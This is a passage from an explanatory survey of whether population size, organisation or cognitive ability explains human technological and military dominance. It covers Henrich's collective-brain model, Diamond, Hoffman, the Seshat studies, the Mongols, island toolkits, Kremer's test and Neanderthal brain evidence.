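- α is the amount by which a typical copy falls short of the person copied.
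- β is how widely copies vary, through mistakes, guesses and experiments.
- Δz̄ is the change in average skill from one generation to the next.

Henrich assumes that skill follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. Two properties of this curve are enough for the derivation. Its average lies 0.577β above its peak (0.577 is a mathematical constant named after Euler), and the best of N people is expected to stand β ln N above the average. So:

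1. The best person's skill is z_h = z̄ + β ln N.
2. Everyone in the next generation tries to copy that person. The most common result is z_h − α, and the average result is 0.577β higher, at z_h − α + 0.577β.
3. Replacing z_h with its value from step 1 and subtracting the old average, z̄, gives the change:

Δz̄ = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The first term is the loss from imperfect copying. The second is the gain from having an exceptional person to copy and from the occasional learner who surpasses that person. Average skill holds steady when the two cancel out, which happens at a population of

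N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

For a skill with α/β = 7, N* is e^6.423, or about 616 learners. For a harder skill with α/β = 9 it is about 4,550. Mesoudi's *Model 9*, an online tutorial, simulates these two skills and gets the same pattern. The formula gives the following changes per generation, in units of β:

| Learners | Simpler skill (α/β = 7) | Harder skill (α/β = 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | +2.09 | +0.09 |
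| 800 | +0.26 | −1.74 |
| 100 | −1.82 | −3.82 |

A fall from 5,000 learners to 800 would thus leave the simpler skill still improving while the harder one decayed. If people reinvented the lost skill, it would decay again, because there would still be too few learners to maintain it. N is the number of learners, not the whole population. Henrich reduces an estimated 4,000 Tasmanians to 800 learners by leaving out children, older people and whichever sex did not practise the skill. At that ratio, 616 learners implies a population of about 3,100.

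Henrich holds ability constant, since all the people he compares belong to one species. But his formula can also be used to compare the effects of ability and numbers. Lowering α/β from 9 to 7, by copying more accurately, has the same effect on a skill as having 7.4 times as many learners. Because numbers enter only through their logarithm, a small cognitive advantage in learning can offset a large shortage of people. The model was designed to show the importance of population, but it also shows why a species that copies badly could not make up for it with numbers alone.

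The minimum of 616 people comes from an illustrative value of α/β, not from measurements of any real tool. Henrich could only hope that archaeologists would one day estimate the real values by experiment. Raising the ratio from 7 to 8 multiplies the threshold by 2.7. In *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, Vaesen objects that the model makes strong assumptions about how skills are distributed and how selectively people copy. Both assumptions favour large populations. On the Gumbel curve, the best of 616 people is about five standard deviations above the average, compared with about three on a normal curve.

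Henrich also tested a logistic curve and got the same general pattern. When he had learners copy the best person only some of the time and their parents otherwise, change was slower but the threshold stayed the same. In his equation for that case, however, parents pass on their skill without loss. If copying a parent were as unreliable as copying an expert, the threshold would be much higher.

### Cumulative culture in other animals

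In 2011 Boyd and colleagues found no convincing case of animals building up, by social learning, behaviour that none of them could have learned alone. Two experiments published in 2024 came close to providing one. Van Leeuwen and colleagues gave two groups of chimpanzees, 66 animals in all, a puzzle box that took several steps to open. None of them opened it in three months. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each group, and 14 others learned to open it. Bridges and colleagues gave bumblebees a two-step box whose first step brought no reward. They could train demonstrator bees only by adding a temporary reward for that step. A third of the bees that watched the demonstrators learned to open the box without ever receiving the temporary reward.

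Both experiments undermine the claim that only humans can learn from others what they failed to work out themselves. But neither shows animals accumulating their own improvements, because humans supplied the invention in each.

Morgan and Feldman (2024) go further in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, arguing that other animals also accumulate changes to their traditions and can pass them on accurately, so neither feature explains human success. They think human culture is distinctive because the range of things people can add to it has no evident limit. They suggest that this open-endedness comes from the ability to think through long sequences of actions with goals nested inside other goals. If they are right, the collective brain depends on a capacity much like the one Cantlon and Piantadosi describe, and the two accounts conflict less than they seem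 to.

### What came first

In *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, a reply to an essay on AI progress, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit argues against inferring how human culture began from the abilities of people alive today. Culture has shaped human genes for roughly ten thousand generations, so a trait that is exceptional now may be a result of culture rather than its cause. Similarly, chihuahuas are far more harmless than wolves, but this doesn't mean dogs exist because their wild ancestors were unusually harmless. Kulveit adds that many animals already had ways of passing on what they learned, and that fire, easier coordination or symbolic language could have made it worthwhile to pass on more.

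The objection applies directly to the finding that children outscored apes at social learning, since a talent for copying could have developed after there was plenty to copy. It is less of a problem for Henrich's account than for most, because he too thinks that the talent is largely a product of culture and that the process began with ordinary ape abilities. But it means that evidence from living people cannot establish that the process began that way.

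Dated remains can at least show the order of events. *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began during the Middle Pleistocene* (Paige and Perreault, 2024) compares the number of steps needed to make ancient stone tools with the number achievable without cumulative culture, as estimated from other primates' tools and from toolmaking experiments. The ancient tools clearly exceeded that limit only after about 600,000 years ago, whereas Henrich dates the start of cumulative culture to well over a million years ago. Wood, hides and cooking leave fewer traces than stone, so accumulation may have begun earlier than the tools suggest. However, much of the growth in human brain size had already happened by 600,000 years ago.

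## The case that organisation and geography were decisive

All human societies have cumulative culture, so having it cannot explain why Spain conquered Mexico and not the reverse. By 1519, Spain had ocean-going ships, steel and horses, and Mexico had none. Those who stress geography and organisation try to explain such differences without assuming that any people was cleverer than another.

### Diamond's chain from food to conquest

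*Farmer Power*, a chapter of Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), traces conquest to farming. People cannot eat most wild plants and animals, so an acre of farmland typically feeds 10 to 100 times as many people as an acre of wild land. Settled mothers also have children about every two years, while women who must carry infants from camp to camp have them about every four. Farmers can store a surplus, and rulers can tax it to feed officials, scribes, metalworkers and full-time soldiers. The Maori of New Zealand were well armed and won some remarkable victories over the British, but they could not keep an army constantly in the field, and 18,000 professional troops eventually wore them down.

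Some continents were much better places to start farming than others. In *Jared Diamond Talk*, a lecture on the website Edge, Diamond lists what makes a large mammal worth domesticating. It must eat food that people can supply, grow quickly, breed in captivity, submit to a leader and stay calm behind a fence. The Americas had over a thousand wild mammal species, but most of the large ones died out around 13,000 years ago, leaving only the llama and alpaca as candidates. Eurasia is bigger and had more suitable species to begin with.

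Eurasia also stretches from east to west, so crops and animals could spread thousands of miles without having to adapt to a new climate or day length. The Americas stretch from north to south. Llamas never reached Mexico, turkeys never reached the Andes, and maize took thousands of years to adapt to North America's short growing season. Eurasians had horses for war, and their livestock carried the ancestors of diseases such as measles, which later killed Native Americans in vast numbers.

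In Diamond's account, geography gave some peoples larger populations, better technology and stronger institutions, and these advantages won the wars. The geographer James Blaut (1999) objects in *Environmentalism and Eurocentrism* that this is environmental determinism, an idea people have used for centuries to justify a Eurocentric history of the world. He complains that Diamond uses the environment to explain every main tendency of history and leaves only minor details to culture.

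An idea's bad history doesn't make it false, but Blaut's complaint about culture is harder to answer when comparing societies within Eurasia. China and western Europe shared the same long east–west landmass, and both had wheat, horses and smallpox. Yet western Europe was poor and politically weak in the Viking age, and a thousand years later it ruled much of the world. Diamond argues in the book's epilogue that mountains and an indented coastline kept Europe divided into competing states, while China was easier to unite. That explanation is incomplete without a theory of why competition between states should produce better weapons, and why it did so more in Europe than elsewhere.

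### Hoffman's tournament model

Gunpowder came from China, and armies throughout Eurasia used it expertly, but by the 1700s Europeans led in the technology. In *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?*, the economic historian Philip Hoffman (2012) argues that competition alone cannot explain this lead, and offers a model of when competition improves weapons.

Two rulers fight over a prize worth P. Ruler 1 raises z₁ units of military resources, such as soldiers and guns, at a cost of c₁ per unit, and ruler 2 raises z₂ at a cost of c₂. The costs are partly political, because a ruler whose subjects resist taxes pays more for each regiment. Each ruler's chance of winning equals that ruler's share of the total resources, so ruler 1 expects to gain

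P × z₁/(z₁ + z₂) − c₁z₁

Ruler 1 keeps adding resources until one more unit costs exactly as much as it adds to the expected prize, which happens when c₁ = Pz₂/(z₁ + z₂)². For ruler 2 the condition is c₂ = Pz₁/(z₁ + z₂)². Adding the two equations and rearranging gives total military spending, counted in units of resources:

z₁ + z₂ = P/(c₁ + c₂)

With a prize of 100, the model gives these results:

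| Unit costs | Resources raised | Total | Chance of winning | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 25 and 25 | 50 | 50% and 50% | 25 and 25 |
| 1 and 4 | 16 and 4 | 20 | 80% and 20% | 64 and 4 |
| 4 and 4 | 6.25 and 6.25 | 12.5 | 50% and 50% | 25 and 25 |

Rulers also pay a fixed cost to have an army or navy. If that cost is 10, the weaker ruler in the middle row would be worse off fighting and so gives in without a war. An overwhelmingly strong state may therefore have nobody to fight. In the bottom row, the rulers are evenly matched and willing to fight, but neither can raise much.

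Military technology improves through learning by doing. Each unit of resources used in war is another chance to find a better gun or formation, and both sides can adopt the best one found. Progress therefore depends on total spending, and the loser's share contributes as much as the winner's. Henrich reasons similarly that each extra learner is another chance that someone will be exceptional.

Hoffman derives four conditions for sustained progress in gunpowder weapons:

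- Wars are frequent, which requires a valuable prize and rivals of similar strength.
- Rulers can raise large amounts of money and men at low political cost.
- They spend it on gunpowder weapons and not on older ones.
- They can easily adopt improvements, including their enemies'.

Only western Europe met all four conditions without interruption from 1400 onwards, according to a passage from Hoffman's later book quoted in Insight Turkey. European kings fought for glory as well as land, and their subjects bore most of the cost.

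China was a single large state for long periods, and its most dangerous enemies were nomads on horseback, against whom early guns were of limited use. According to EH.Net's review of *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, Chinese taxes were also low, and defence against nomads left less money for the navy. Japan improved its firearms quickly during its sixteenth-century civil wars, but its armies had no one to fight after the Tokugawa shoguns unified the country around 1600. Indian rulers fought constantly in the eighteenth century but struggled to raise revenue. The Ottomans also collected much less tax than their western rivals, and spent part of it on cavalry and on galleys, which could carry few guns.

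Japan is the best evidence for the model, because the same country made progress while it had internal rivals and largely stopped when it had none. The comparison between regions is weaker evidence, because with one leader and a handful of laggards, it is easy to find a condition that each laggard failed to meet.

Hoffman's argument also requires that a lead in gunpowder produced conquests overseas. He told Caltech Magazine in *The Power of Gunpowder* (2016) that gunpowder "allows a small number of people to exercise a lot of influence". The political scientist Jason Sharman, however, doubts that Europeans had much military superiority outside Europe before the late eighteenth century.

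### The Seshat tests

A larger sample makes it harder to fit a theory to a few cases. Seshat is a databank in which historians and archaeologists record facts about past societies, century by century. Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021), in *Rise of the war machines*, used it to study 373 societies in 35 regions from the Neolithic to the Industrial Revolution. They rated each society on 46 military technologies, from metals and armour to fortifications, and combined the ratings into one score. They then tried to predict a region's score from its score and other conditions a century earlier.

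The previous score was by far the best predictor, since people rarely forget how to make weapons they still need. These were the others in the best model:

| Predictor | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Spread of iron and cavalry | 0.047 |
| World population | 0.039 |
| Technology of societies with related languages | 0.037 |
| Closeness to the Silk Routes | 0.027 |
| Farm productivity | 0.020 |

The coefficients are standardised, so a rise of one standard deviation in the spread of iron and cavalry predicts a rise of 0.047 standard deviations in military technology a century later. This effect is small, but it can build up over many centuries. Farm productivity was the least reliable predictor, and its effect did not hold in every check.

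Societies adopted military technology through contact with others that had it, while their own population, territory and institutions had no detectable effect. Arabia, for example, was still a region of small societies around 300 CE, when it adopted much of the military technology found elsewhere in Eurasia as its trade with the Persian and Roman empires grew.

This result conflicts less than it seems to with Hoffman's view that a ruler's ability to raise taxes is essential. In his model, progress depends on the rivals' total spending, and they copy one another's improvements, so neighbours with very different governments could have similar weapons. Seshat's measure also does not separate inventing a weapon from adopting it, and only four of its 35 regions are in Europe. It is a better test of how weapons spread across Eurasia than of why Europe moved ahead after 1400.

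*Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022) tested 17 possible causes of the growth of states, in more than 100,000 combinations. It measured growth by a society's size, its levels of hierarchy and the specialisation of its government. Iron and cavalry had the strongest effect on all three. Other military technology, the productivity of farming and the time since farming began also helped. Irrigation, trade, money and class divisions made little or no consistent difference.

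Their best model for size was

next size = −0.24 + 1.2 × size − 0.04 × size² + 0.10 × yield + 0.00002 × years of farming + 0.16 × (iron and cavalry)

Yield is in tonnes per hectare, and the last variable rises from 0 to 2 when a region gets both iron and cavalry. Size combines population, territory and the largest settlement on a scale where each extra point means a tenfold increase. Getting both iron and cavalry adds 0.32 points, making a society about twice as large a century later as it would otherwise have been. An extra tonne of grain per hectare makes it about 26% larger.

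Growth eventually levels off because the squared term is negative. With a yield of 1.5 tonnes and 5,000 years of farming, these rounded coefficients imply a stable size equivalent to about 110,000 people without iron and cavalry, and about 2 million with them. Historically, the first very large empire in each major part of Eurasia appeared three or four centuries after cavalry did.

The evidence therefore supports part of Diamond's causal chain. Farming came before large states, usually long before, and the most common gap was about two thousand years. But 23% of the regions where farming was common by 500 BCE had no large state before 1500, so farming alone was not enough. The Comanche of North America show how much power a people could gain from one transfer of technology. After Spanish horses spread north from Mexico, the Comanche came to control the southern Great Plains in the eighteenth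 century, though neither the continent's shape nor their inborn abilities had changed.

The Inca are a problem for this account, because they built a huge empire without iron or cavalry. Turchin and colleagues point out that the Inca had llamas to carry supplies, whereas the Aztecs, whose armies moved everything on foot, controlled less than 30,000 square kilometres. The historian Walter Scheidel (2026), in *Toward a New Universal History?*, replies that llamas do little to explain such a large and varied empire. Scheidel admires the project but finds that historians have mostly ignored it, so the specialists best placed to find mistakes in its conclusions have hardly looked at them. Only one of the 20 latest works to cite one of Turchin's books was about history.

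Using data from one century to predict the next helps establish the order of events, but something else could have driven both. The measure of military technology is also meant as a proxy for the intensity of war. People build walls when they fear their neighbours, so the test cannot fully separate the effect of better weapons from that of greater danger.

In these tests, institutions appear mainly as an effect of war and farming. Organisation could still have been decisive, because war could have produced better institutions through badly organised societies repeatedly losing. Turchin's *The Great Holocene Transformation* (2025) takes this view. According to a summary by the Complexity Science Hub, the Vienna institute where Turchin works, competition between societies pushed them to grow and to develop institutions that let more people cooperate. And if neighbouring societies tend to have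 similar weapons, something other than weapons must often decide which of them wins.

### The Mongol conquests

Historians usually estimate that the tribes of Mongolia numbered 700,000 to a million people when Genghis Khan united them in 1206. The Jin empire in northern China had about 50 million, and the Song empire to its south had at least as many. The Mongols attacked the Jin in 1211 and had destroyed their empire by 1234. They finished conquering the Song in 1279, by which time they had also taken Iran, Iraq and much of Russia.

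In *Farmer Power*, Diamond attributes the victories of steppe peoples to horses, saddles and stirrups. Horses help explain why steppe peoples so often threatened farmers, but the Jin had horses too. Their rulers were Jurchens from Manchuria with a strong cavalry tradition, and Jin defenders used gunpowder bombs against the Mongols besieging Kaifeng in 1232. The Mongols' main weapon, the composite bow, was ancient and widespread.

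The armies were much closer in size than the populations. *The Secret History of the Mongols*, a thirteenth-century chronicle, lists 95 units of a thousand men in 1206, and the Persian historian Rashid al-Din counted 129,000 soldiers at Genghis's death in 1227. If the 95 units were at full strength, they contained 10 to 14% of the entire Mongol population. Herding families could spare so many men because women and children could look after the animals. A farming state of 50 million people that put 1% of them under arms would have 500,000 soldiers. It would outnumber the Mongols by at least 50 to 1 in population but only about 5 to 1 in troops.

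Mobility further reduced the odds against the Mongols. They learned to ride and shoot as children, and each rider took several horses on campaign so that he could switch to a fresh one. They could concentrate on one city while defenders had to guard many. The shah of Khwarazm, whose empire covered much of Iran and Central Asia, divided his army among its cities, and Genghis captured them one after another in 1220 and 1221.

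Speed was useful only because separate forces could follow a common plan. In April 1241 one Mongol army defeated the Poles and Germans at Legnica, and two days later another defeated the Hungarians at Mohi, several hundred kilometres away. The Mongols organised their army in tens, hundreds, thousands and ten thousands, so a commander needed to give orders to only about ten subordinates. *Cliodynamics and State Origins Theory*, a critical article on Turchin's book, discusses this decimal system alongside cavalry as one of the military revolutions of the steppe. Earlier steppe peoples had used it too, but Genghis went further and split up many of the old tribes among the new units, which weakened the loyalties that had kept the Mongols fighting one another. He also promoted able outsiders such as Jebe, one of his best generals, who had first fought against him.

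Good organisation then let the Mongols add the people they defeated to their own side. Turkic horsemen joined the army, Uyghurs supplied a script and clerks, and Chinese engineers ran sieges. The Song fortress of Xiangyang held out from 1268 until 1273, when engineers from the Middle East built more powerful stone-throwing machines for the Mongols. Song officers who had changed sides helped build a river fleet. By then most of the troops attacking the Song were not Mongols, so the side that won the war drew on far more people than the original Mongol population of under a million.

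The Mongols also benefited from divided enemies, since the Song had helped them destroy the Jin. They depended on grassland. The historian Denis Sinor argued that the plains of Hungary could not have fed their horses for long, which may be one reason they left in 1242. Their seaborne invasions of Japan and Java failed. In 1260 the Mamluks of Egypt, many of whose soldiers had grown up as horsemen on the same steppe, defeated them at Ain Jalut in Palestine.

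Organisation is still the best candidate for what changed in 1206. The previous generation of Mongols had the same horses, bows and pastures, but used their strength on feuds. Genghis's talent probably had much to do with the change, but his successors kept conquering for half a century after his death. From 1260 his grandsons fought one another, and the western and eastern armies never again campaigned together as they had in 1241.

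## Whether larger populations have better technology

The Mongols numbered under a million, but they could besiege great cities with the help of engineers from much larger societies. A population with nobody to learn from has to invent its own tools and remember how to make them. Henrich's model predicts that a small, isolated population will end up with fewer and simpler tools. Islands are a good place to test this prediction, because the sea limits how much people can borrow from their neighbours.

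### Islanders, farmers and foragers

In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared ten Pacific island groups around the time Europeans first arrived. They counted the tools people used for fishing and gathering shellfish, and the parts in each tool. In the science writer Matt Ridley's examples, a stick for prying clams off a reef has one part, and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever has 16. Islands with more people, such as Hawaii with 275,000, had more kinds of tools and more complicated ones.

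Ten cases from one ocean could easily mislead. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) reports a similar test on 40 farming and herding societies in Africa, Asia, the Americas and Oceania. Population explained 27% of the variation in the number of food-getting tools and 39% of the variation in their total number of parts, with all variables on logarithmic scales. Adding rainfall and temperature, as rough measures of the risk of food shortages, barely improved the prediction.

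Hunter-gatherers don't fit the pattern. Collard had earlier studied 20 hunter-gatherer groups from around the world and found that population size had no effect on their toolkits. The toolkits varied with temperature and plant growth instead, which suggests that people make more elaborate tools where they are more likely to fail to get food. For example, a hunter who may starve after losing one seal has good reason to build a complicated harpoon. *Tool use as adaptation* describes a similar result for North American foragers in the sixteenth to eighteenth centuries. *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) counts eight studies that tested population size against at least one rival cause. Only the Pacific study and the study of farmers and herders found that population size mattered.

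Collard and colleagues suggest that numbers might matter for farmers but not for foragers because small foraging groups share information better, or because population size has an effect only above some threshold. Their largest foraging group had about 12,000 people, and many of the farming societies were far larger. Kline and Boyd suspect that the forager studies counted the wrong people, since a band of 500 that often meets its neighbours may be learning from thousands. Collard and colleagues reply that their population figures for farmers also ignored contact with other groups, yet still predicted the farmers' tools. The reply isn't conclusive, because foragers who move often between camps may learn from many more outsiders than settled farmers do.

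Vaesen and colleagues point out a problem with the positive results too. Large societies tend to have specialists, and a full-time blacksmith can master harder techniques than someone who also has to farm. Specialisation reduces the number of people learning each craft, so in Henrich's model it should make crafts worse. If specialists are the reason that larger societies have better tools, organisation is partly responsible, a possibility that neither study allowed for.

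Small island populations of birds often sing simpler and less varied songs than mainland ones, according to *The effect of habitat health and environmental change on cultural diversity* (2025). Among Dupont's larks, song diversity rises with population size. Songs are not tools, but because birds have no craft specialists, these cases make it more plausible that population size has some effect by itself.

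It is also unclear what a count of parts measures. In Henrich's model a complex skill is one that is hard to copy, and making a trap with 16 parts could be easier to learn than making a good stone blade. *Through Time and Across Traits* distinguishes the variety of tools, the number of components in a finished tool and the number of steps needed to make it. Theoretical results also depend on how complexity is defined. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014) found in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* that population size matters much less in models that define complexity by how far a tool's parts depend on one another.

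### What Tasmania lost

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had no boomerangs, spear-throwers or stone tools with handles, all of which mainlanders used. The archaeologist Rhys Jones argued that Tasmanian culture slowly declined during its isolation, and Henrich built his model to explain that decline.

Vaesen and colleagues answer that bone points are the only kind of artefact the Tasmanians are known to have given up, probably about 4,000 years ago. Making one takes little skill, since the maker just breaks a long bone and rubs the end on something rough. Yet the Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, waterproof shelters and seaworthy bark canoes, which take more skill. In Henrich's model, the hardest skills should disappear first.

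This is a strong objection to the claim that Tasmania lost complex technology, though wood and fibre rot, so other losses could have left no trace. The objection does not explain why the Tasmanians had fewer kinds of tool than the mainlanders. They may have had too few inventors, no access to what mainlanders invented later, or less need for some of the tools. The size of the population is also uncertain, with colonists' estimates for the period before European settlement ranging from about 2,000 to 20,000. Henrich used 4,000.

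The inhabitants of Flinders Island, off Tasmania's north-east coast, died out some 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. They may have lost skills they needed, but a very small population can also die out with all its skills intact. *Life on the edge*, a 2026 study of early foragers on Malta, lists unstable population size and reduced cultural diversity as separate dangers for small island groups.

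### Experiments with group size

Experiments can vary group size without differences in climate or specialisation affecting the results. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) recruited 366 male students (according to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*) and put them in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. The students played a computer game in which they made a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net. Between attempts, they could see their group members' scores and study one member's design. Larger groups were better at retaining the more complicated skill and more often improved on what they had learned.

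Two other experiments support this. Muthukrishna and colleagues found that people who could learn image editing or knot-tying from five predecessors preserved the skill better than people who had only one. Kempe and Mesoudi, in *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, got a similar result with 80 people solving jigsaw puzzles.

Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed Derex's data and concluded that larger groups did worse. Derex, Beugin and colleagues replied that group and individual results bear on different questions. A group can preserve a skill through one expert even if its average member is no better than anyone else. One expert may be enough for a society to survive, provided others can still learn from that person. The game also began with a demonstration of a working net, so it mainly tested whether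 groups could keep a complex skill, as *Complexity and technological evolution* notes, and is weaker evidence about how they acquire one.

*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019) reports the opposite result with paper planes. The researchers divided 543 students among four conditions. In one, students worked alone and built eight planes each. In the other three, each student built one plane after looking at one, two or four planes from the previous "generation", with the same average viewing time per plane.

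| Planes available to learn from | Change in flight distance from first to eighth generation |
|---|---|
| Only the builder's own earlier plane | +1.38 m |
| One | +1.21 m |
| Two | +0.22 m |
| Four | −0.23 m |

The changes with two and four planes were too small to distinguish from zero. Larger groups started with an advantage, since the best of four first-generation planes usually flew further than a single plane did, but later generations did not increase it.

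Fay and colleagues think the students had too much to remember. People can hold about four chunks of information in mind, and each plane took up at least three: its shape, its flight distance and the way to fold it. Students in every condition tended to copy the better planes, but their copies became less accurate as the number of planes grew. Planes in the larger groups also had more folds, so students may have been mixing designs.

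This could explain why the experiments conflict. Derex's and Muthukrishna's participants could find the best performer and ignore everyone else, as learners do in Henrich's model, while Fay's had to look at every plane. Outside the laboratory, apprentices rarely study a hundred craftsmen at once. A large population is useful to them if they can tell from reputation or price whom to copy.

### Why contact matters as well as size

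In *Greater than the sum of its parts?*, Creanza, Kolodny and Feldman (2017) simulated populations that invent, forget and exchange tools. Each person has a small chance of making a major invention, which brings several accessories with it. Major inventions can then combine in pairs to make further tools.

Doubling the population doubles the number of major inventions. It also halves the chance of losing each one, because more people know it. The stock therefore levels off at four times its former size, so it grows with N², where N is the number of people. Four times as many inventions make about 16 times as many pairs, so the number of combinations grows with N⁴. If one population of N has one unit of each kind of tool, the totals are:

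| Population | Inventions and accessories | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate populations of N | 2 | 2 |
| One population of 2N | 4 | 16 |

In one simulation, a single population of 50 had about 40,000 tools, while two isolated populations of 25 had about 8,000 between them. The first total is higher than any real band of 50 people has, partly because the simulation treats every combination as useful and puts no limit on what people can remember. Creanza and colleagues warn that the exact relationship between population size and number of tools depends heavily on such details, and they did not fit it to real data.

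Evidence from real societies suggests a much weaker effect. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (2025) reports that cultural complexity tends to rise with the logarithm of population, so each doubling of population adds a similar amount of complexity. Music and language do not clearly evolve faster in larger populations, and innovation has not kept pace with the growing number of scientists.

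Memory limits are one possible reason. *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword* (Ben-Oren, Kolodny and Creanza, 2023) models a population in which tools become harder to retain as their number grows. Doubling the population from 10 to 20 people quadrupled the number of tools, from 5 to 20, but doubling it from 10,000 to 20,000 raised the number by only 18%. Large populations could escape this limit by dividing into guilds that each remembered different things, but the number of tools then varied more as the population grew and shrank. When a population varied between 600 and 1,000 people, it had between 1,520 and 3,580 tools with ten guilds, and between 2,140 and 2,850 without guilds.

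Contact can partly make up for small numbers. In the 2017 model, a single migrant brings a burst of new combinations, but a small population gradually forgets them unless more migrants follow. Ben-Oren, Strassberg and colleagues (2023), in *Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size*, found that even very rare contact could have a lasting effect. In their simulation, an isolated population of 200 had 40 tools. Contact with a population of 400 raised this to about 135, even though fewer than one person moved between the two per hundred time steps. An isolated population would need roughly 370 people to have as many tools. An anthropologist could easily miss contact that rare, so two groups of the same size could have very different toolkits for no apparent reason.

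### Kremer's test

The economist Michael Kremer applied the idea to all of human history in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). His simplest model assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Technology then improves at a rate proportional to population. Better technology feeds more people, so population should grow faster as it gets larger. By Kremer's figures, the population was 4 million in 10,000 BCE and growing by 0.0045% a year, 170 million in the year 1 and growing by 0.056%, and 3 billion in 1960 and growing by 2%. Growth has slowed since then, which Kremer attributes to rising incomes.

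Modern countries are a poor test of the model because they copy one another's technology. Belgium is rich largely because it can use inventions from elsewhere, so its small population hardly matters. Kremer therefore looked at regions that had almost no contact after the ice age ended and melting ice raised the seas, flooding the land bridges between them. He used land area as a stand-in for their populations at the time of separation.

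| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Old World | 83.98 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38.43 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.69 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018 to 0.074 |

Kremer ranks the four regions' technology in 1500 in the same order as their initial populations. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers with a larger set of tools than the Tasmanians. If technology had nothing to do with initial population, the chance of the four regions falling into this order would be one in 24. Adding Flinders Island, whose people had died out, as a fifth region lowers the chance to one in 120.

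These odds are weaker evidence than they look, because the regions differed in more than population. Eurasia also had the farming advantages that Diamond emphasises. Geography could have produced the same ranking even if the number of inventors made no difference, and five cases are too few to separate the two explanations. Kremer's model also fits the size of the gaps poorly. When he set it to match the Old World, it predicted 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, less than a sixth of the density he estimated.

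In a preliminary paper, *Population and Technology*, Birchenall (2007) proposes comparing the Americas with sub-Saharan Africa, since both stretch from north to south and had few animals suitable for domestication. Birchenall argues that sub-Saharan Africa had more people but fewer large cities and no clear technological lead. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because sub-Saharan Africans smelted iron, which nobody in the Americas did, and because the Sahara never completely cut off contact.

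Better technology supports more people, an effect that Ashraf and Galor (2011) found in data for the years 1, 1000 and 1500. Population density in 1500 therefore cannot show whether larger populations produce better technology. Kremer avoids this problem by using land area, but his long-run population series has a different problem. Birchenall points out that a common source for the earliest figures assumed that humans kept spreading into new areas and living more densely, which builds accelerating growth into the data.

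Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a related model to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. In the fitted model, an economy ten times larger grows about 3.5 times as fast, compared with ten times as fast under strict proportionality. That still implies a strong effect of size, but the result depends on similarly uncertain early figures. The model also predicts that output becomes infinite, with a median date of 2047, so some part of the relationship must fail before then.

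Britain is a smaller example of the effects of isolation. According to Kremer, it fell behind the rest of Europe after the sea cut it off around 5500 BCE. Immigrants brought farming around 4000 BCE and metalworking around 2300 BCE, so Britain did not need a population large enough to invent either.

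## Why the Neanderthals disappeared

Like the early Britons, the Neanderthals met immigrants from a larger population, but they fared worse. They had lived in Europe and western Asia for more than 300,000 years. *Homo sapiens* settled permanently in Europe from about 45,000 years ago, and the Neanderthals disappeared within roughly 5,000 years.

The disappearance of the Neanderthals is the closest thing there is to a test of whether intelligence or numbers matters more for dominance. Their ancestors had separated from those of modern humans more than 500,000 years earlier, so the minds of the two populations could well have differed. But both lived in small bands and hunted large animals with stone-tipped spears, and neither had farms, states or horses. There are therefore fewer rival explanations than for the conquest of Mexico.

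### Skulls and genes

Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* had brains of similar size. According to Discover Magazine, 23 Neanderthal skulls held brains of 1,172 to 1,740 cubic centimetres, and 60 Stone Age *Homo sapiens* skulls held brains of 1,090 to 1,775. The argument that *Homo sapiens* had a cognitive advantage starts from skull shape instead. Neanderthal braincases were long and low, whereas those of living people are round. *Frequently asked questions*, Fisher and Gunz's (2018) guide to their research on skull shape, explains that the difference might reflect a change in the brain's wiring, but that no fossil brain tissue exists to check this.

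Their team studied brain scans of about 4,500 living Europeans, who each carry a little Neanderthal DNA, and found two stretches of that DNA that make the braincase very slightly less round. One lies near a gene that helps to produce nerve cells, and the other lies near a gene that helps to insulate nerve fibres. The team did not claim that carriers think any differently.

Kochiyama, Ogihara and colleagues (2018), in *Reconstructing the Neanderthal brain using computational anatomy*, tried to estimate the size of individual brain regions by digitally stretching scans of living people's brains to fit the inside of each fossil skull. They concluded that Neanderthals had a relatively small cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps with movement and also with language and memory. But they had only four Neanderthal skulls. The estimated cerebellum in these was 11.6% to 14.0% as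 large as the cerebrum, the main part of the brain. The figures for two early *Homo sapiens* from the Israeli caves of Skhul and Qafzeh were 13.9% and 13.7%, so one Neanderthal slightly exceeded both.

Genes seem to offer more direct evidence, because researchers can read Neanderthal genomes and put Neanderthal versions of genes into living cells. Only about a hundred proteins differ consistently between living people and Neanderthals. One of them, TKTL1, differs by a single amino acid. Pinson and colleagues (2022), in *Human TKTL1 implies greater neurogenesis in frontal neocortex of modern humans than Neanderthals*, gave mouse embryos one version or the other. Only the modern version increased the number of stem cells that produce neurons for the outer brain. Replacing the modern version with the Neanderthal one in human brain organoids (small clumps of brain tissue grown in a dish) reduced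 the number of these stem cells and of neurons.

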